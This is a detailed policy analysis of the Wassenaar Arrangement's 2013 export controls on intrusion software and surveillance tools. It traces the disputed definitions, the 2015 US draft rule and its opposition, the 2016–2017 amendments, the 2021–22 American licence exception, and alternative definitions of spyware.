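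Under the 2013 text, a handwritten exploit needed no licence, but a tool that produced the same exploit did. Bratus and colleagues saw no clear point at which code stops being part of an uncontrolled program and becomes a controlled tool. It might be when a programmer moves the code into a library, or when a script starts to fill in a template. Bratus later added the example of an exploit toolkit, which may be little more than a collection of exploits with simple scripts for adapting them. Each exploit could cross a border without a licence, but the collection might need one.

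The structure also extended any mistake in the definition to related tools. If the definition wrongly covered one technique for repairing software, the entries covered the specialised tools for producing such repairs and installing them on thousands of machines. Entry 4.D.1.a also covered the software for building those tools.

In one example from security research, an attacker assembles an attack from fragments of code already present in the target program. The designers of the first defences did not allow for software that could find the fragments automatically. Software makers had no realistic test of their defences until security researchers built compilers that did this. The 2013 text would have controlled those compilers, but not an attack that someone assembled by hand.

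The entries covered only tools "specially designed or modified" for intrusion software. They did not cover ordinary compilers, even when people used them to produce exploits, so the multiplying effect was limited to specialised security tools. Bratus still argued that a burden on these tools favours attackers, because defenders have to protect a whole organisation or the whole internet and can do so only with automation.

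### The case that the wording was narrow

Privacy International concluded from its talks with the drafters that they had never meant to control legitimate research tools. It found this credible partly because the British government was then spending £860 million over five years to promote the country's cybersecurity industry, and was very unlikely to have ignored the effect on exporters. The entries covered only "specially designed" tools, so Privacy International expected products such as Nessus, a commercial program that scans networks for known flaws, to remain uncontrolled. It was less sure about penetration-testing products, and noted that much would depend on how each government applied the text.

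Anderson compared the wording with the vendors' product documents and found both the intrusion-software control and the network-surveillance control "narrowly-tailored". Anderson judged that FinFisher's and Hacking Team's products had no conceivable use in strengthening security. FinFly ISP, for example, was so closely tied to FinFisher's implant that it could do almost nothing on a network except deliver it. An official who knew the products could easily tell them from a security auditor's tools.

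This is good evidence that the text covered its intended targets but weaker evidence that it covered little else, because Anderson examined the spyware vendors' catalogues in detail and only a few defensive products. Some of those defensive products, including Metasploit, fell outside the controls only because anyone could get them. Anderson also conceded that the word "delivery" would cause the most uncertainty. FinFisher had based one of its products on BackTrack, an open-source toolkit for security auditors. To tell such products apart, Anderson advised officials to use sensible criteria that are not in the control text: a product's advertising, its customers, and whether its maker had partnerships with spyware vendors.

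### Classifying software by inspection

Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold Canvas, argued on the blog CyberSecPolitics in 2018 that officials have to rely on such criteria because they cannot classify software by looking at it. An inspector can identify a stealth coating from its manufacturing characteristics, but no similar measurement shows that a program bypasses address randomisation, and people may disagree about what "bypass" means. Officials therefore look at how the software is marketed and how they expect it to be used, though the seller may not know how it will be used. Aitel's general rule is that a control without a performance threshold will apply to a large population that its drafters do not care about.

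Aitel thinks even the long list of conditions in the network-surveillance item failed to solve this. Modern breach-detection products, which companies use to spot intruders, also collect, index and search network data and map the relations between users. BIS does not regard these products as surveillance systems. It points out that most do not search by personal identifiers and that the item covers only networks on the scale of a city or country, but it acknowledges that it has no precise technical measure of that scale.

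Aitel's comparison goes a little too far, because an analyst can often test whether a program gets past a particular safeguard. The analyst cannot learn from such a test whether the target device's owner consented or who the maker's intended customers were. The definition leaves out both of these facts, which separate most defensive work from spying.

Officials could still have settled several of the disputes by interpretation. Detours and BlackICE would have been outside the controls if officials had insisted on the evasion condition, which the text supports. Accepting Anderson's view that an exploit alone is not intrusion software would have also excluded exploit generators and private flaw reports. BIS has since made a similar choice about programs that are intrusion software but also deliver other intrusion software. It treats them only as intrusion software, so they need no licence.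 But many exploits literally meet the definition, so one government could accept Anderson's view and another could reject it, and a researcher working with colleagues in both countries could not rely on it.

To exclude malware sandboxes, an official would have had to add a limit that the entries did not contain. No interpretation could have excluded commercial penetration-testing tools, because a tester's console and a spy's console may do the same things. The difference is that the tester has the client's permission, which was not a criterion in the 2013 text.

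## Why did the controls meet strong opposition in the United States but not in Europe?

The US government drafted stricter rules than the Wassenaar text required and asked for public comment before they took effect. The European Union had already adopted the same entries in an update of its control list and had kept the exemption for retail software. Few European researchers seem to have paid attention until officials began to explain what the entries meant.

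### The draft rule of May 2015

In its draft of 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring a licence for sending the controlled items to any country except Canada. The requirement covered technology for developing intrusion software.

American exporters can often avoid applying for a licence by using a "licence exception", a standing permission for certain goods, buyers or destinations. BIS proposed to withdraw almost all of these exceptions for the new items, mainly keeping one for exports to or for the US government. Companies would have lost the exception for mass-market software, which lets them export ordinary retail products. They would also have lost one for encryption products, which some sellers of penetration-testing tools could use because their tools contained encryption. BIS said it expected to issue broad licences to make up for this, but it did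 not set out their terms.

Under the draft, officials would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to established business partners in allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would have judged other applications case by case, partly on human rights grounds. But they would normally have refused a licence for any item that contained or supported rootkits or zero-day exploits, a rule called "presumptive denial". This could have affected ordinary security products, because penetration testers often add new exploits to their tools, and a tool that accepts them arguably "supports" zero-day exploits even if its maker supplies none.

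Applicants would have had to either explain how they had kept such capabilities out of a product or declare that it had them. BIS could also have requested the parts of the source code that performed the controlled functions.

The table separates what BIS took from Wassenaar from what it added.

| Subject | Wassenaar text of 2013 | American draft of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of intrusion software | Evasion plus one of two actions | The same |
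| Tools and systems | Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 | The same |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | Licence needed | Licence needed, but only for "required" technology; the preamble included proprietary research on vulnerabilities |
| Destinations and exceptions | Left to each state | Every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions |
| Retail software | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Rootkits and zero-day exploits | No special policy | Presumptive denial |
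| Source code | No provision | BIS could request it |

BIS could have removed most of its additions without consulting other countries, but dropping the definition or the technology clause would have departed from what the United States agreed to in 2013.

### Conversations as exports

The draft would have been especially hard on research teams because of the older "deemed exports" rule. Under that rule, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as an export to the colleague's home country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. A company that makes controlled machine tools can comply by keeping foreign staff away from a few drawings. Compliance is harder for a security team, whose members discuss new flaws every day and often come from several countries.

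*Wassenaar* (2017), the transcript of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing held in January 2016, includes a case from the American software company VMware. A researcher in Poland, whose parent company was in the Netherlands, found a flaw in a VMware product. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, the programmers who wrote the fix were in India, and several of the American staff were foreign nationals. Iain Mulholland, a senior security engineer at VMware, said the companies would have needed licences under the controls to share information from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of these to the United States, and from the United States to Canada. He said they would have needed several more just to share it "across cubical walls" in America.

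The list is not quite right. BIS had exempted Canada, and EU law lets most dual-use items move between member states without a licence. But Mulholland left out India, which would have required a licence if the explanation of the flaw fell under the technology clause. Even with these corrections, one repair would have required several licences.

Synack, which pays outside researchers to test its clients' systems, worked with people in 35 countries. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reports that one of its executives thought a deemed-export requirement would make the business untenable.

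### The official answers

BIS soon published answers to frequent questions about the draft. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, explained in written testimony (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016) that the first questions had shown that security specialists understood the draft's terms differently from export-control officials.

In its answers, BIS confirmed that the Wassenaar exemptions for published technology, basic scientific research and patent applications would apply, which EFF welcomed. But BIS did not restore the exemption for retail software. EFF gave the example of jailbreaking tools, which remove a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. Wassenaar exempted these tools if they were generally available to the public, but the American draft might have required a licence for them unless they were also in the public domain.

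Other answers drew attention to an incentive to publish flaws rather than report them privately. Published information falls outside American export rules, so a researcher could post a working attack online without a licence, or give it to conference organisers for publication. Explaining it privately to a foreign software company might have required one. EFF objected that when researchers report a flaw and the company fixes it, the details are often never published. Mulholland later warned Congress that some researchers would respond to the rule by publishing their findings immediately, so that attackers would learn of a flaw at the same time as the company that had to fix it.

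BIS also addressed whether companies would have to give the government their zero-day exploits to get a licence. It repeated that it could request the relevant code, and added that it already had this power over encryption products. EFF pointed out that some of the affected tools contained no encryption, so their makers would face the demand for the first time.

The answers also contradicted each other on whether a researcher could send a company a working exploit. Bratus concluded that the draft was still too broad and ambiguous, even with these answers.

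### The comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 264 comments before it closed the consultation in July 2015, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. The comments mostly concerned intrusion software. BIS noted when it issued its final rule years later that the network-surveillance item in the same draft drew far fewer comments.

Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would have to request thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Google had paid more than $4 million to outside researchers from over 30 countries for finding flaws. Its staff discussed flaws by email and instant message, in bug-tracking and code-review systems, and in person, and the controls could apply to all of these discussions. BIS had said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not need a licence,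 but Google believed that it sometimes would. The company wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer, and wanted its own engineers to be able to share information across borders without a licence. It also asked for a simple flowchart showing when a licence was needed.

The antivirus company Symantec told the U.S. House of Representatives that it needed fewer than a dozen licences at the time and would need at least 1,000 more under the draft. Symantec took six months on average to prepare an application, while BIS had estimated 58 minutes. The BIS estimate was for completing the standard form, whereas Symantec's figure presumably included gathering technical information and getting legal advice.

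These estimates came from companies that wanted to stop the rule, and not all of them were accurate. Cristin Flynn Goodwin, a Microsoft lawyer, said at the hearing that the company received over 1,000 vulnerability reports a year and might need three to five licences for each. Goodwin understood that the total, 3,000 to 5,000, would exceed all the licences that the Commerce Department granted, but BIS had processed nearly 25,000 applications in fiscal year 2013. The companies were also assuming that most reports would contain controlled technology and need separate licences, whereas the broad licences that BIS expected to issue could each have covered many exchanges. Still, at that rate Microsoft's reports alone would have increased the bureau's workload by more than a tenth, and people trying to fix a flaw would have had to wait.

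### Supporters who wanted a narrower rule

Some critics supported controls on spyware. Anderson (2015) and five organisations, including EFF, Human Rights Watch and Access, argued in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* that BIS could write a rule narrow enough to address the human rights problem without restricting security research. Two weeks earlier, leaked documents from Hacking Team had shown that its customers included Ethiopia, Bahrain and Sudan.

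Anderson and the organisations asked BIS to restore the mass-market exception and to issue broad licences for any remaining penetration-testing products sold to users outside government. They proposed limiting the technology clause to knowledge sent to governments, or for military or police purposes. A researcher would then have needed a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign intelligence agency, but not to a German software company. They also asked BIS to review the rule regularly, in case it proved too broad or too narrow.

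Their proposal depended on who the customer was, which the Wassenaar definition left out. BIS could have adopted it without reopening the international text, because members decide for themselves when to grant licences and exceptions. Google, Symantec, VMware and Microsoft thought the members would have to change the text itself. Although Privacy International had campaigned for controls on spyware, it also found, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

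### The memory of the encryption controls

The American opposition stemmed partly from the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, which had left many engineers distrustful of export controls. The government had classified strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption. In 1995 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government, with EFF's support, for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. The government lifted most of the restrictions from 1999 onwards. Critics concluded from this episode that export controls could make ordinary computer users less secure and drive business abroad.

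People on several sides of the 2015 dispute compared the controls to the earlier encryption rules. Anderson and the organisations behind the joint comments warned BIS against repeating the complexity and overreach of those rules. At the hearing, Loretta Sanchez, a Democrat from California, recalled opposing them about 20 years earlier because she feared the United States would lose its lead in the technology.

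BIS had also partly modelled the draft on its existing encryption rules. It justified removing the mass-market exception by noting that it already excluded encryption software in the same way. The encryption rules also provided a precedent for the power to request source code. A company whose product contained encryption would have had to satisfy both sets of rules and file its encryption paperwork with a coordinator at Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency. These connections gave people who had followed the earlier dispute good reason to be suspicious.

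The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas spyware is used against someone else. This is probably why EFF, which had fought the encryption controls in court, was willing to accept a narrow control on spyware.

### The hearing of January 2016

In December 2015, 125 members of Congress joined the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat James Langevin in a letter of concern to the president's national security adviser. Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 12 January 2016.

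Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation at Wassenaar, said that the negotiators had meant to control only purpose-built suites of spyware, and that the industry's reaction had surprised them. Commerce had shown the original idea to its technical advisory committees, made up of industry volunteers, and they had not objected. Symantec's representative, Cheri McGuire, replied that as far as the company knew, no cybersecurity firm had sat on those committees. She also understood that the committees had seen different wording from what the Wassenaar members later adopted. Wolf said that Commerce had become worried, especially about the technology clause, only when its staff began to draft the American rule. Commerce had therefore asked for public comments instead of issuing a final rule at once, a step Wolf called unprecedented for a Wassenaar control.

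The members and witnesses also disagreed about whether export controls could work for such software. Mulholland recalled that Russian officers who came to inspect the British army's missile launchers had a list of 36 and counted 36. Mulholland then held up an enlarged copy of the code for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The code was 40 lines long, and anyone could photocopy or email it.

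Langevin went through Wassenaar's criteria for adding an item to the list, including whether members can specify it objectively and control its export. Vann Van Diepen, a senior State Department official, answered that these were factors to weigh, not a checklist. He said governments had controlled software for over 25 years, and also controlled disease-causing organisms that people could dig up in their own gardens. This is a reasonable defence of controls on things that are easy to copy or find, but it does not solve the problem of specification, because a government can name a bacterium more precisely than it can define a program that "defeats" a safeguard.

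Van Diepen (2016), in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", but the State Department did not yet agree to renegotiate. He noted that the controls were in the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which gave each government considerable freedom in applying them. Ganzer added that 31 members had already implemented the controls and that all 41 would have to agree to a change. An official from the Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend American networks, wanted the government to reconsider the merits of the draft.

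The administration decided within seven weeks. On 1 March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, wrote to companies and associations that had commented on the draft. She told them that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, a note by the American law firm Wiggin and Dana. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2016) quotes another part of the letter, where she mentioned the industry's concerns about the remaining controls on tools. Pritzker wrote that because every member had to approve any change, "we cannot predict the outcome of these discussions and negotiations".

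### Adoption in Europe

The EU adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, before the American draft appeared in 2015, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). The changes took effect in the EU at the end of 2014. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU regulations to require export licences for spyware; UK supports regulation* quotes a British government spokesperson, who accepted that such technologies had legitimate uses but said they threatened national security and human rights.

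In August 2015, Britain's Export Control Organisation published guidance on the new entries that was milder in some respects than the American draft. iTnews reported that British officials exempted mass-market software and said they did not intend to hinder security research. They aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99 percent within 60.

But the British reading of the entries was not especially narrow. It covered some transfers within a company and exempted little exploit research beyond demonstrations that open a calculator. British law could also apply to knowledge that never left the country. *Exporting software and technical information* (2016), a post on the government's export-licensing blog, warned that this could happen "in certain circumstances" and that readers might become exporters without leaving the office.

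The guidance soon drew complaints similar to those in the United States. Tom Cross, the security executive whom iTnews interviewed, argued that even the British timetable was too slow when new zero-day flaws appeared every week. In July 2015, a month before the guidance came out, a British researcher had withheld details of exploits from an academic paper for fear of breaking the rules. The University of Cambridge (2015) pointed its researchers to the guidance in September, about nine months after the controls became law.

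### Explaining the difference

The stricter American terms account for much of the anger at the draft. European companies kept the retail exemption, and the EU's controls had no presumptive denial for zero-day capabilities. But the technology clause was also in force in Europe, without the word "required" that BIS had added to narrow it. Mulholland told Congress that an exemption for transfers within a company would not be enough, because VMware also depended on reports from outsiders, many of whom lived in countries that had already adopted the controls.

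Another explanation is that the United States had far more to lose. Goodwin said that about 81 percent of the world's security companies were American. Mulholland thought that the other members had seen no harm because they did not have "particularly vibrant industries". Van Diepen objected that people in those countries were customers of the American companies and would need licences to send those companies information. The objection is fair, since Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out the local rules. It probably also mattered that the three companies Wolf named as intended targets, Hacking Team, Gamma and Vupen, were all based in Europe. European governments were dealing with a scandal at home, while American companies faced a new burden because of other companies' products.

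A further reason may be that European researchers still reported flaws despite the controls. More than half of the flaws reported to VMware in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries, and Mulholland believed that the reporter would have needed a licence in most cases. VMware received the reports anyway, even from small European research firms. European officials may have read the technology clause more narrowly than Mulholland did, or the researchers may not have heard of it or expected anyone to enforce it.

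American companies had more reason to expect enforcement, since a wrong decision could be a crime, and large firms employed lawyers to avoid such mistakes. They may therefore have read the draft as broadly as its wording allowed. However, none of the witnesses compared prosecutions in the United States and Europe, so the evidence for a difference in enforcement is weak.

There is better evidence that the controls attracted less notice in Europe. According to Wolf, no other government had published a proposed rule and asked its industry to comment. In Britain the controls were in force for about eight months before officials published detailed guidance, and researchers then made many of the same objections as the Americans. Van Diepen's observation that other members had applied the controls for over a year "without apparent controversy" is therefore weak evidence that the wording was clear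 or harmless. If Commerce had followed its usual practice and issued a final rule without asking for comments, the American controls might also have attracted little notice at first.

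## What did the renegotiation of 2016 and 2017 change?

In December 2016 the Wassenaar members narrowed the entries on tools. A year later they exempted software updates, vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. They did not change the definition of intrusion software, and the text still covers commercial penetration-testing products. The United States did not apply the amended text until March 2022, when it added a licence exception that depends mainly on the customer and the intended use.

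### The American delegation

The United States had asked the other members to remove the technology clause. For the entries on tools, Pritzker promised only further discussions about "serious scope and implementation issues" (letter quoted in Maurer, 2016).

The delegation now included two technical experts from industry. Iain Mulholland of VMware had testified to Congress in January, and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, specialized in bug bounties. Moussouris writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that they attended the expert working group's meetings from June 2016 and did not represent any government department. Their job was to point out what a proposed wording would cover by accident. She compared the process to writing a program and having a hacker "find some unintended functionality", according to The Parallax's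 *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*.

### The plenary of December 2016

Abdollah (2016) reported for the Associated Press, in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*, that the members agreed to limit the entries on tools to code for the "command and control" of malware but did not accept the other American requests. James Langevin, the congressman who had led the opposition to the draft rule, said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that he was "deeply disappointed", particularly about the controls on technology.

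Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so it is not public who objected or why. SecurityWeek noted that more than half of the 41 members belonged to the European Union, and quoted an observer who blamed the EU's dual-use regulation. The European Commission was then revising that regulation, and the early assumption was that the revision would not clarify the legitimate uses of intrusion software. This is thin evidence that EU states blocked the change, and Langevin told The Parallax that there had been "pretty broad agreement" in December to accept the American language or something similar.

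The consensus rule favours whatever text is already on the list, because one member can block a change that most others support. An objection from any member would have kept the technology clause out in 2013, but the same rule later let any member block its removal. Most members had already put the 2013 text into their own law and had little reason to hurry, and a failed proposal had to wait a year for the next plenary.

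The need for consensus probably also influenced the members' decision to add an exemption rather than delete the technology clause. Deletion would have required every member to give up a control it had adopted. The exemption, which all of them accepted in December 2017, released researchers from the clause but kept it for spyware vendors.

Even the new exemptions were hard to get. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris called them a form of "end-use decontrol", meaning that they depend on what people do with an item instead of what the item is. Arms-control specialists dislike such exemptions because an exporter can lie about the purpose. Moussouris said the Americans persuaded the other delegates with specific technical examples of work that the text obstructed. She gave CyberScoop the example of WannaCry, a worm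 that spread around the world in May 2017. Defenders in many countries shared the same code while they worked out how to stop it, and she thought incidents like this would overwhelm any licensing system.

Moussouris said that the whole effort took 18 months and that 90 percent of the work was negotiating definitions. The delegates did not even agree on what "technology" meant, since the term includes source code in some countries and not in others. By comparison, the same plenary updated the control on fast computers by raising a number, from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops.

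### The old and new wording

| Subject | Text of 2013 | Amended text | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and systems (4.A.5 and 4.D.4) | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software | 2016 |
| Software updates (4.D.4) | No exemption | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises them and the result is not intrusion software or a controlled tool | 2017 |
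| Technology (4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c) | No exemption for security work | Does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response | 2017 |
| Checks by governments (4.E.1) | No provision | The exemption does not reduce authorities' rights to check compliance | 2017 |
| Definition of intrusion software | Evasion plus one of two actions | The same | Unchanged |

Hinck dates the "command and control" wording to 2017, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the American rule that applied the changes, attributes all of them to the December 2017 list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's official summaries, however, show two stages. The 2016 summary lists an amendment to the opening words of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, and none to the technology clause. The 2017 summary lists the new notes to 4.D.4 and 4.E.1, and no change to 4.A.5. Neither summary quotes the words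 "command and control", but King's presentation did in July 2017, five months before the second plenary.

In security, "command and control" means how an attacker directs infected machines. The phrase is narrower than "operation" and "communication", which on a plain reading had covered the sandboxes where antivirus companies run captured malware. The amended entries probably leave out a sandbox that only watches what a program does, because it isn't commanding the program. It is less clear whether they cover a sandbox that imitates the attacker's server and sends the program orders. The members did not add a definition of the phrase to the list.

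The narrower wording could also have left some spyware components uncontrolled. Anderson had classed FinFisher's relay servers under "communication". A relay that also passes on the operator's commands clearly belongs to command and control, but a vendor that built one only to receive data could argue that it does not.

The exemption for updates settled the dispute over products like Chrome's automatic updater. It also required the owner's permission, which the definition of intrusion software does not mention. FinFly Web, the FinFisher tool that offers the implant as a fake update, does not qualify for the exemption because it delivers intrusion software. The members did not write a similar condition for penetration testing, where it would have been harder to apply. A company can build an updater that works only on its customers' machines, but a testing tool can attack any network its user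 points it at.

The note on compliance partly answers the worry about false claims. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) reproduces the American version, in which the exemption "does not diminish national authorities' rights to ascertain compliance". A government can therefore ask someone who claims the exemption to show that the exchange was a disclosure. BIS reads the note as allowing it to request information about exempted technology, and says it does not intend to impose further compliance measures.

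### A flaw reported abroad

The researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a German company's software can now explain it to the company without a licence. The exemption covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. The technology clause does not apply to these exchanges, whether or not an exploit counts as intrusion software. Mulholland's VMware example also becomes much simpler, since everyone in the chain from Poland to India was helping to fix the flaw.

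The exemption depends on the recipient and the purpose. If the researcher sends the same explanation to a friend at a university in Zurich who has no part in repairing the software, the technology clause may still apply unless the researcher publishes the explanation. The clause may also apply to a sale to a broker who supplies intelligence agencies, and the members presumably wanted to keep control of that kind of transfer.

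### A botnet sample shared between responders

A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls. Suppose a security team in Warsaw captures the program that infects the computers and the server software that sends it commands, and wants to send both to a team in Toronto that is coordinating the response.

The program is intrusion software and needed no licence even in 2013. The team's written analysis could have fallen under the technology entries, but the 2017 exemption for cyber incident response now covers it. Entry 4.D.4 covers the server software because it is specially designed for the command and control of intrusion software, and the exemption applies only to the technology entries.

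Moussouris seems to have thought the changes went further. Her article gives the sharing of "command and control software" during a botnet attack as an example of what the old text obstructed, and says that such sharing is now exempt. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, relied on her account and welcomed the exchange of such tools among responders. The new wording clearly supports this only for information about the server software.

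National definitions differ on the same point. The American definition, as quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes incident response as exchanging "necessary information", while the UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) has "necessary information or 'software'". The British addition suggests that officials wanted responders to be able to share programs too, but a wider definition of incident response does not by itself extend an exemption from the technology entries to the software entry. In countries that treat source code as technology, the team in Warsaw might be exempt if it sent the server's source code but not if it sent the finished program.

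### A penetration-testing product sold abroad

The amendments changed very little for the vendor of a commercial testing product. The tester's console still directs a program on the client's machines, which is command and control in the ordinary sense. The exemptions do not help, because one covers updates and the others cover technology, while the vendor is selling a tool. In July 2017, King listed penetration-testing software among the controlled items in a presentation whose slides already included the "command and control" wording.

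Open-source testing tools remain exempt, as they were in 2013. Vendors of closed-source products still have to apply for a licence unless their government offers an exception.

### What the members left alone

Neither plenary changed the definition of intrusion software. Bill Wright of Symantec told CyberScoop that the amendments addressed "some of the most egregious impacts of the controls", but that the basic problem was still the "vast over-breadth" of the definition. Hinck likewise found it unclear how the new text affected legitimate security tools not used for disclosure or incident response. The technology clause also remained, although the United States had set out to remove it.

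Bromley and Maletta wrote in September 2025 that the notes do not explicitly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits, and that some governments appear to use the controls to regulate advanced versions of both. Their source for this is British guidance from August 2015, which predates both amendments and so is weak evidence of current practice. The American position is better documented, since BIS still treated much testing software as controlled in its 2022 answers.

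### The American rule of 2021

The United States took more than four years to apply the amended text. BIS published an interim rule on 21 October 2021, delayed its effective date from January to March 2022, and issued a final version that May. BIS received only 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with hundreds on the 2015 draft.

The rule requires a licence for the Wassenaar items, but in most cases a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets any exporter export them without applying to BIS first. The exception does not apply to exports on a list of exclusions. ACE covers the tools and technology connected with intrusion software, as well as the network-surveillance systems that Wassenaar listed in 2013.

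The exclusions use the country groups in American export law. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain the countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran and Cuba. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about security or weapons. Its most relevant subgroups here are D:1, for national security, and D:5, for countries under American arms embargoes. China and Russia are in both. The table follows the text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in force in August 2026, as published in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

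| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in group E:1 or E:2 | No |
| A government user in group D | No, apart from some help with cyber incidents for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private user in D:1 or D:5 | Only for vulnerability disclosure, incident response, or tools and technology sent to a favoured user |
| Anyone else | Yes |
| Anyone who the exporter has reason to know will use the item on a system without its owner's or operator's permission | No |

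The favoured users are foreign subsidiaries of American companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civil health institutions. An American vendor can sell a testing product to a bank in Shanghai under ACE, but would need a licence to sell it to a security firm there. It can use ACE to sell to a private company in Israel but not to an Israeli ministry, because Israel is in other parts of group D. The American headquarters in Iván Arce's example could normally use ACE to send the testing tool to its foreign subsidiary.

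ACE also solves much of the problem that conversations can count as exports, because its exclusion for private users in D:1 and D:5 countries does not apply to deemed exports. A Chinese engineer on a security team in California can therefore discuss controlled technology with colleagues, provided the engineer is not acting for a government. An Iranian colleague without permanent residence still cannot, unless the conversation falls under the exemption for disclosure or incident response. That exemption removes the technology from the control, so BIS applies it to any recipient.

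The last row of the table is the closest the American rule comes to separating spyware from security work. The exporter loses ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". Unlike a spy, a penetration tester has this authorization. A court order does not come from the phone's owner, so on a plain reading a spyware vendor could not rely on ACE even to sell to the police of an allied country.

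Much of this resembles the customer-based approach that Anderson and five organisations proposed in 2015. The renegotiation also freed researchers in other member states to report flaws to American companies, which an American exception could not have done.

How useful ACE is depends on how easily an exporter can establish the facts. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says that ACE may cover exports to most countries but is so "highly fact-specific" that it helps with only a narrow range of transactions. BIS expected the rule to have little effect. In trade data for 2020, it found 980 shipments in the existing categories that the rule touched, of which 120 went to countries in D:1 or D:5 and would need a licence application. These numbers are far below the thousands of licences that companies had predicted in 2015, but they count recorded shipments in older categories, while most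 of the companies' estimates concerned technical discussions and reports of flaws.

### The revisions of 2022

Several of the 12 comments concerned the term "government end user", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left vague. BIS responded with a list that includes state research institutes, as well as utilities, airlines and arms suppliers in which a government owns at least 25 percent or can appoint most of the board. The term also includes anyone who acts on a government's behalf. One company warned that under this definition it would have to check the affiliations of foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters before talking to them, which would discourage work with them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to make these checks, but kept the requirement.

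BIS also refused to widen the definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Commenters had pointed out that researchers share information unrelated to any particular repair, some of it to prevent future incidents. BIS replied that much of what they described, such as information about attackers' tactics, had never been controlled, and that it would explain this in guidance. The reply is reassuring about American practice, but the researcher with the friend in Zurich still depends on an official's reading of the clause.

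BIS reorganised the exclusions after several people complained of double negatives, a correction that favoured the researchers. It also tightened the interim text, which had let exporters send any of the controlled items to police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan for investigations. BIS had meant to allow only "digital artifacts", the traces that an attack leaves on a system.

The final rule also closed a loophole. Products that contain certain kinds of encryption fall under the encryption rules instead, and the licence exception in those rules did not exclude exporters who had reason to expect unauthorised use. A vendor of intrusion tools could therefore have avoided the restriction in ACE by adding encryption to its product, much as FinFisher's makers could have avoided Britain's earlier control by removing encryption. BIS added the same restriction to the encryption exception for penetration-testing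 tools, code-breaking products and automated tools that look for flaws in networks.

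## What other definitions of spyware have been proposed or adopted?

The Wassenaar definition relies mainly on how a program gets past a device's defences. Later proposals and laws rely on other features, such as whether the program sends out data without permission, whether it is a complete product, what its makers designed it for, and who sells or receives it.

### Software that sends data out

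Bratus and colleagues proposed a replacement for the definition they criticised. They reasoned that surveillance requires someone to receive the data, so governments could control software that sends data out without controlling methods of breaking in. They called the controlled class "exfiltration software".

It consists mainly of software designed to "transmit data it did not create", or data derived from such data. Messages, files and the output of a camera, microphone or location sensor all count. The software is exempt if any of these conditions holds:

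- The creator of the data has given informed permission.
- A user or administrator of the computer has given informed permission.
- System software that a user or administrator set up provides the data as part of the computer's routine and expected behaviour.

The class also includes software designed to send data from one network to another, if someone installs or runs it without direction from a user or administrator of the first network. Informed permission must be explicit, and the person must give it through an interface that makes clear the purpose and scope of the access and names every recipient.

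This definition covers FinFisher's implant directly, whereas the Wassenaar entries cover only the tools around it. It also leaves out most of the security work that caused the dispute, because a fuzzer, an exploit generator and an exploit that opens a calculator do not send out anyone's data.

Programs transmit data constantly, so Bratus and colleagues tested the definition on ordinary products. They argued that phone apps fall outside it because they ask for permission to use sensitive data, such as the phone's location, and that web advertising does too because its data comes only from what users type and from properties of the browser. The advertising argument is weak, because an advertising company's software did not create the search that a user typed. To fall outside the definition, the company would need the user's permission or would have to show that the browser routinely passes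 on the search.

Crash reports raise a similar problem. When a word processor crashes, it may send its maker a copy of part of its memory, including some of the letter the user was writing. The program is exempt if it first shows the user what it will send and to whom. If it sends reports by default and mentions this only in its terms of use, the user has hardly given explicit permission. The maker could still argue that crash reports are routine and expected, but the definition does not specify who must expect them.

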